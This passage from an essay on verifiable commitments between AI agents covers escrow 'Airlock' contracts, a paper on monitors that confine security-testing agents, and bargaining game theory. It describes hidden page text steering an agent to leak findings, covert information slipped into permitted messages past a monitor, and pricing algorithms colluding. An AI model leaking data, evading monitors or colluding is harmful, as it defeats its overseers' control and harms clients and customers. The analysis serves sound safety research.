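The parties can get around this by putting the 100 units in escrow and B's agent in the Airlock. The goal would be that B has signed a split giving A at least 60. Once B signs, its agent proves this and requests payment, which A can't veto, just as the family can't withhold the 300 EUR. However, the theorems don't guarantee that the transfer succeeds or that the Airlock handles the request before the deadline.

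Commitments can also depend on earlier deals. Suppose A and B will divide 100 units several times, and A commits to averaging at least 60 over the deals it has signed so far. A's agent can sign for 70 and then for 50, which averages 60. It can't sign for 50 first, even if it plans to get 70 next time, because the commitment has to hold after every deal.

Like any other way of holding an asset, the Airlock can't prevent side payments or stop a copy of A's agent from doing a job for less.

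### When a monitor is enough

The Airlock can check whether *x* ≥ 60 itself, so it hardly needs a proof. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) takes this simpler approach. A monitor decides whether to allow each action, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

They developed it for AI agents that look for security holes in a client's websites. Such an agent has to be able to attack the client's machines but nobody else's. In their example, the contract permits two types of web request, at most 10,000 requests in total, and reports only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor allows an action if it meets five conditions:

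- Its target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract permits actions of this kind.
- The contract doesn't specifically forbid it.
- It keeps every running total within its budget.
- Any information it declares that it will disclose goes to an approved recipient.

If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to a similarly named site owned by somebody else, the monitor blocks the next request. It also blocks the agent from sending its findings to an attacker if hidden text on a page leads it to try.

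Their main theorem states that the actions the monitor lets through satisfy the contract, whatever the agent attempts. This holds because the monitor adds an action to the record only if it meets all five conditions given the actions already there. Lean has checked this theorem as well. Like Ciliberto and colleagues, they have to assume that the agent can't bypass the monitor. Their paper covers the formal model, not a working enforcement system.

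A monitor can easily enforce A's floor, and B would then not have to trust that a proof checker is sound or that a tool's model is correct. But the contract language is too limited to express the promise about averages. Earlier actions affect the monitor's decision only by using up budgets, so if it allows a deal for 50 after a deal for 70, it must also allow the deal for 50 on its own. The software that reports actions to the monitor could add the running average to each report, but then B would have to trust that software to calculate it correctly.

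The monitor also checks only actions, not their consequences. If a permitted booking can lead to extra fees, whoever writes the contract has to establish beforehand that the fees will be harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues leave that work to the agent, whose proof has to cover every result in the tool's model. The monitor is the better choice for a bargaining commitment with a fixed floor. Proofs become worthwhile when A's obligations depend on what outside services might do, or on combinations of deals too varied to cover with a fixed rule.

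Monitors can miss information hidden in permitted messages. David and colleagues exclude the contents of these messages from their guarantee, so A's agent could send B a permitted offer with a comment saying that A's manager will take 50.

### Does B gain from being able to check?

If these systems become common, B will be able to check most commitments, and this may leave it worse off. Suppose B can't check, and A knows it. A then has no reason to actually bind itself, since bluffing is safer. If every A reasons like this, B can hold out against all of them and get 50. But if B can check, A binds itself and sends the proof. B must then choose between 40 and nothing, so it gets at least 10 less than if it couldn't check.

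The calculation of a check's value to B held the share of real commitments fixed. Once A has made its choice, a check that is accurate and requires few resources can only help B. The harm comes from A knowing in advance that B will check.

Let *k* be the share of A's that would really bind themselves if B couldn't check, and *m* the share that would really bind themselves if B could. If *k* is below 20%, B holds out when it has no checker and averages 50(1 − *k*). With a perfect checker, B averages 50 − 10*m*, so the checker makes B worse off if *m* is more than five times *k*.

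| Real commitments if B can't check (*k*) | Real commitments if B can check (*m*) | B's average without a checker | B's average with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 49 | 47 |
| 10% | 30% | 45 | 47 |
| 20% | 30% | 40 | 47 |

If *k* is 20% or more, B would do no better than 40 without a checker, so having one can't hurt. The argument against checking is therefore strongest where real commitments are rare now and new tools would make them common.

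B could announce that it will ignore all proofs, but A may not believe this, because if A binds itself anyway, ignoring the proof gets B nothing. B would need a credible commitment of its own, and could use an Airlock to bind itself to refusing less than 50. If it does this before A commits, A can't do better than an even split. If both sides simultaneously bind themselves to demanding 60, both get nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes such incompatible demands as a standard way for bargaining to fail when each side is unsure what the other will accept.

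Requiring both parties to sign a contract doesn't protect B either. A can sign one with a friendly third party, promising never to accept less than 60 from B, and then show it to B. Schelling's house buyer did much the same with his bet.

The best reply is that dividing 100 units is an unfavorable example for B. The units already exist, so A's commitment can only move them from B to A or destroy them. Many agreements create something new. Suppose the trip and the visa are worth 400 EUR more to the family than the travel costs, and arranging them costs the agency 200 EUR in work. With a fee of 300 EUR, each side gains 100 EUR. Without enforcement, the agency could take the fee and do nothing if paid first, and the family could refuse to pay if the agency worked first. If neither will go first, neither gains anything. The escrow solves this only because both sides can check the contract.

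Checking can also make it safer to share information. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites research in which agents reveal private facts only with a guarantee that doing so won't leave them worse off. This can allow efficient agreements that uncertainty would otherwise prevent. The ability to check generally helps B if it mostly meets partners that need a guarantee before they will cooperate, and hurts B if it mostly meets opponents that want to commit first.

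Threats are worse for B than hard bargaining because B gets nothing for paying except that A leaves it alone. Suppose A has B's private files and threatens to publish them unless B pays. If publishing would also hurt A, perhaps through legal trouble, B can dismiss the threat. The threat becomes believable if A can prove that it has bound itself to publish unless B pays.

An agreement that benefits both parties may still harm other people. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, citing *Multi-Agent Risks*, that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes strong evidence that pricing algorithms in Germany's gasoline market learned to collude, which raised prices for drivers. Cartels often break down because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. If two sellers' agents could sell only through an Airlock, under a clause that set a minimum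 price, neither seller could secretly undercut the other, and their customers would have no say in the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that using an Airlock for certain contracts could require extra approval or public disclosure. A host could refuse to enforce a minimum price or a threat. But the software is open and anyone can host it, so A could look for a host that enforces any contract. The refusal would then matter only if B and others didn't believe commitments from such hosts.
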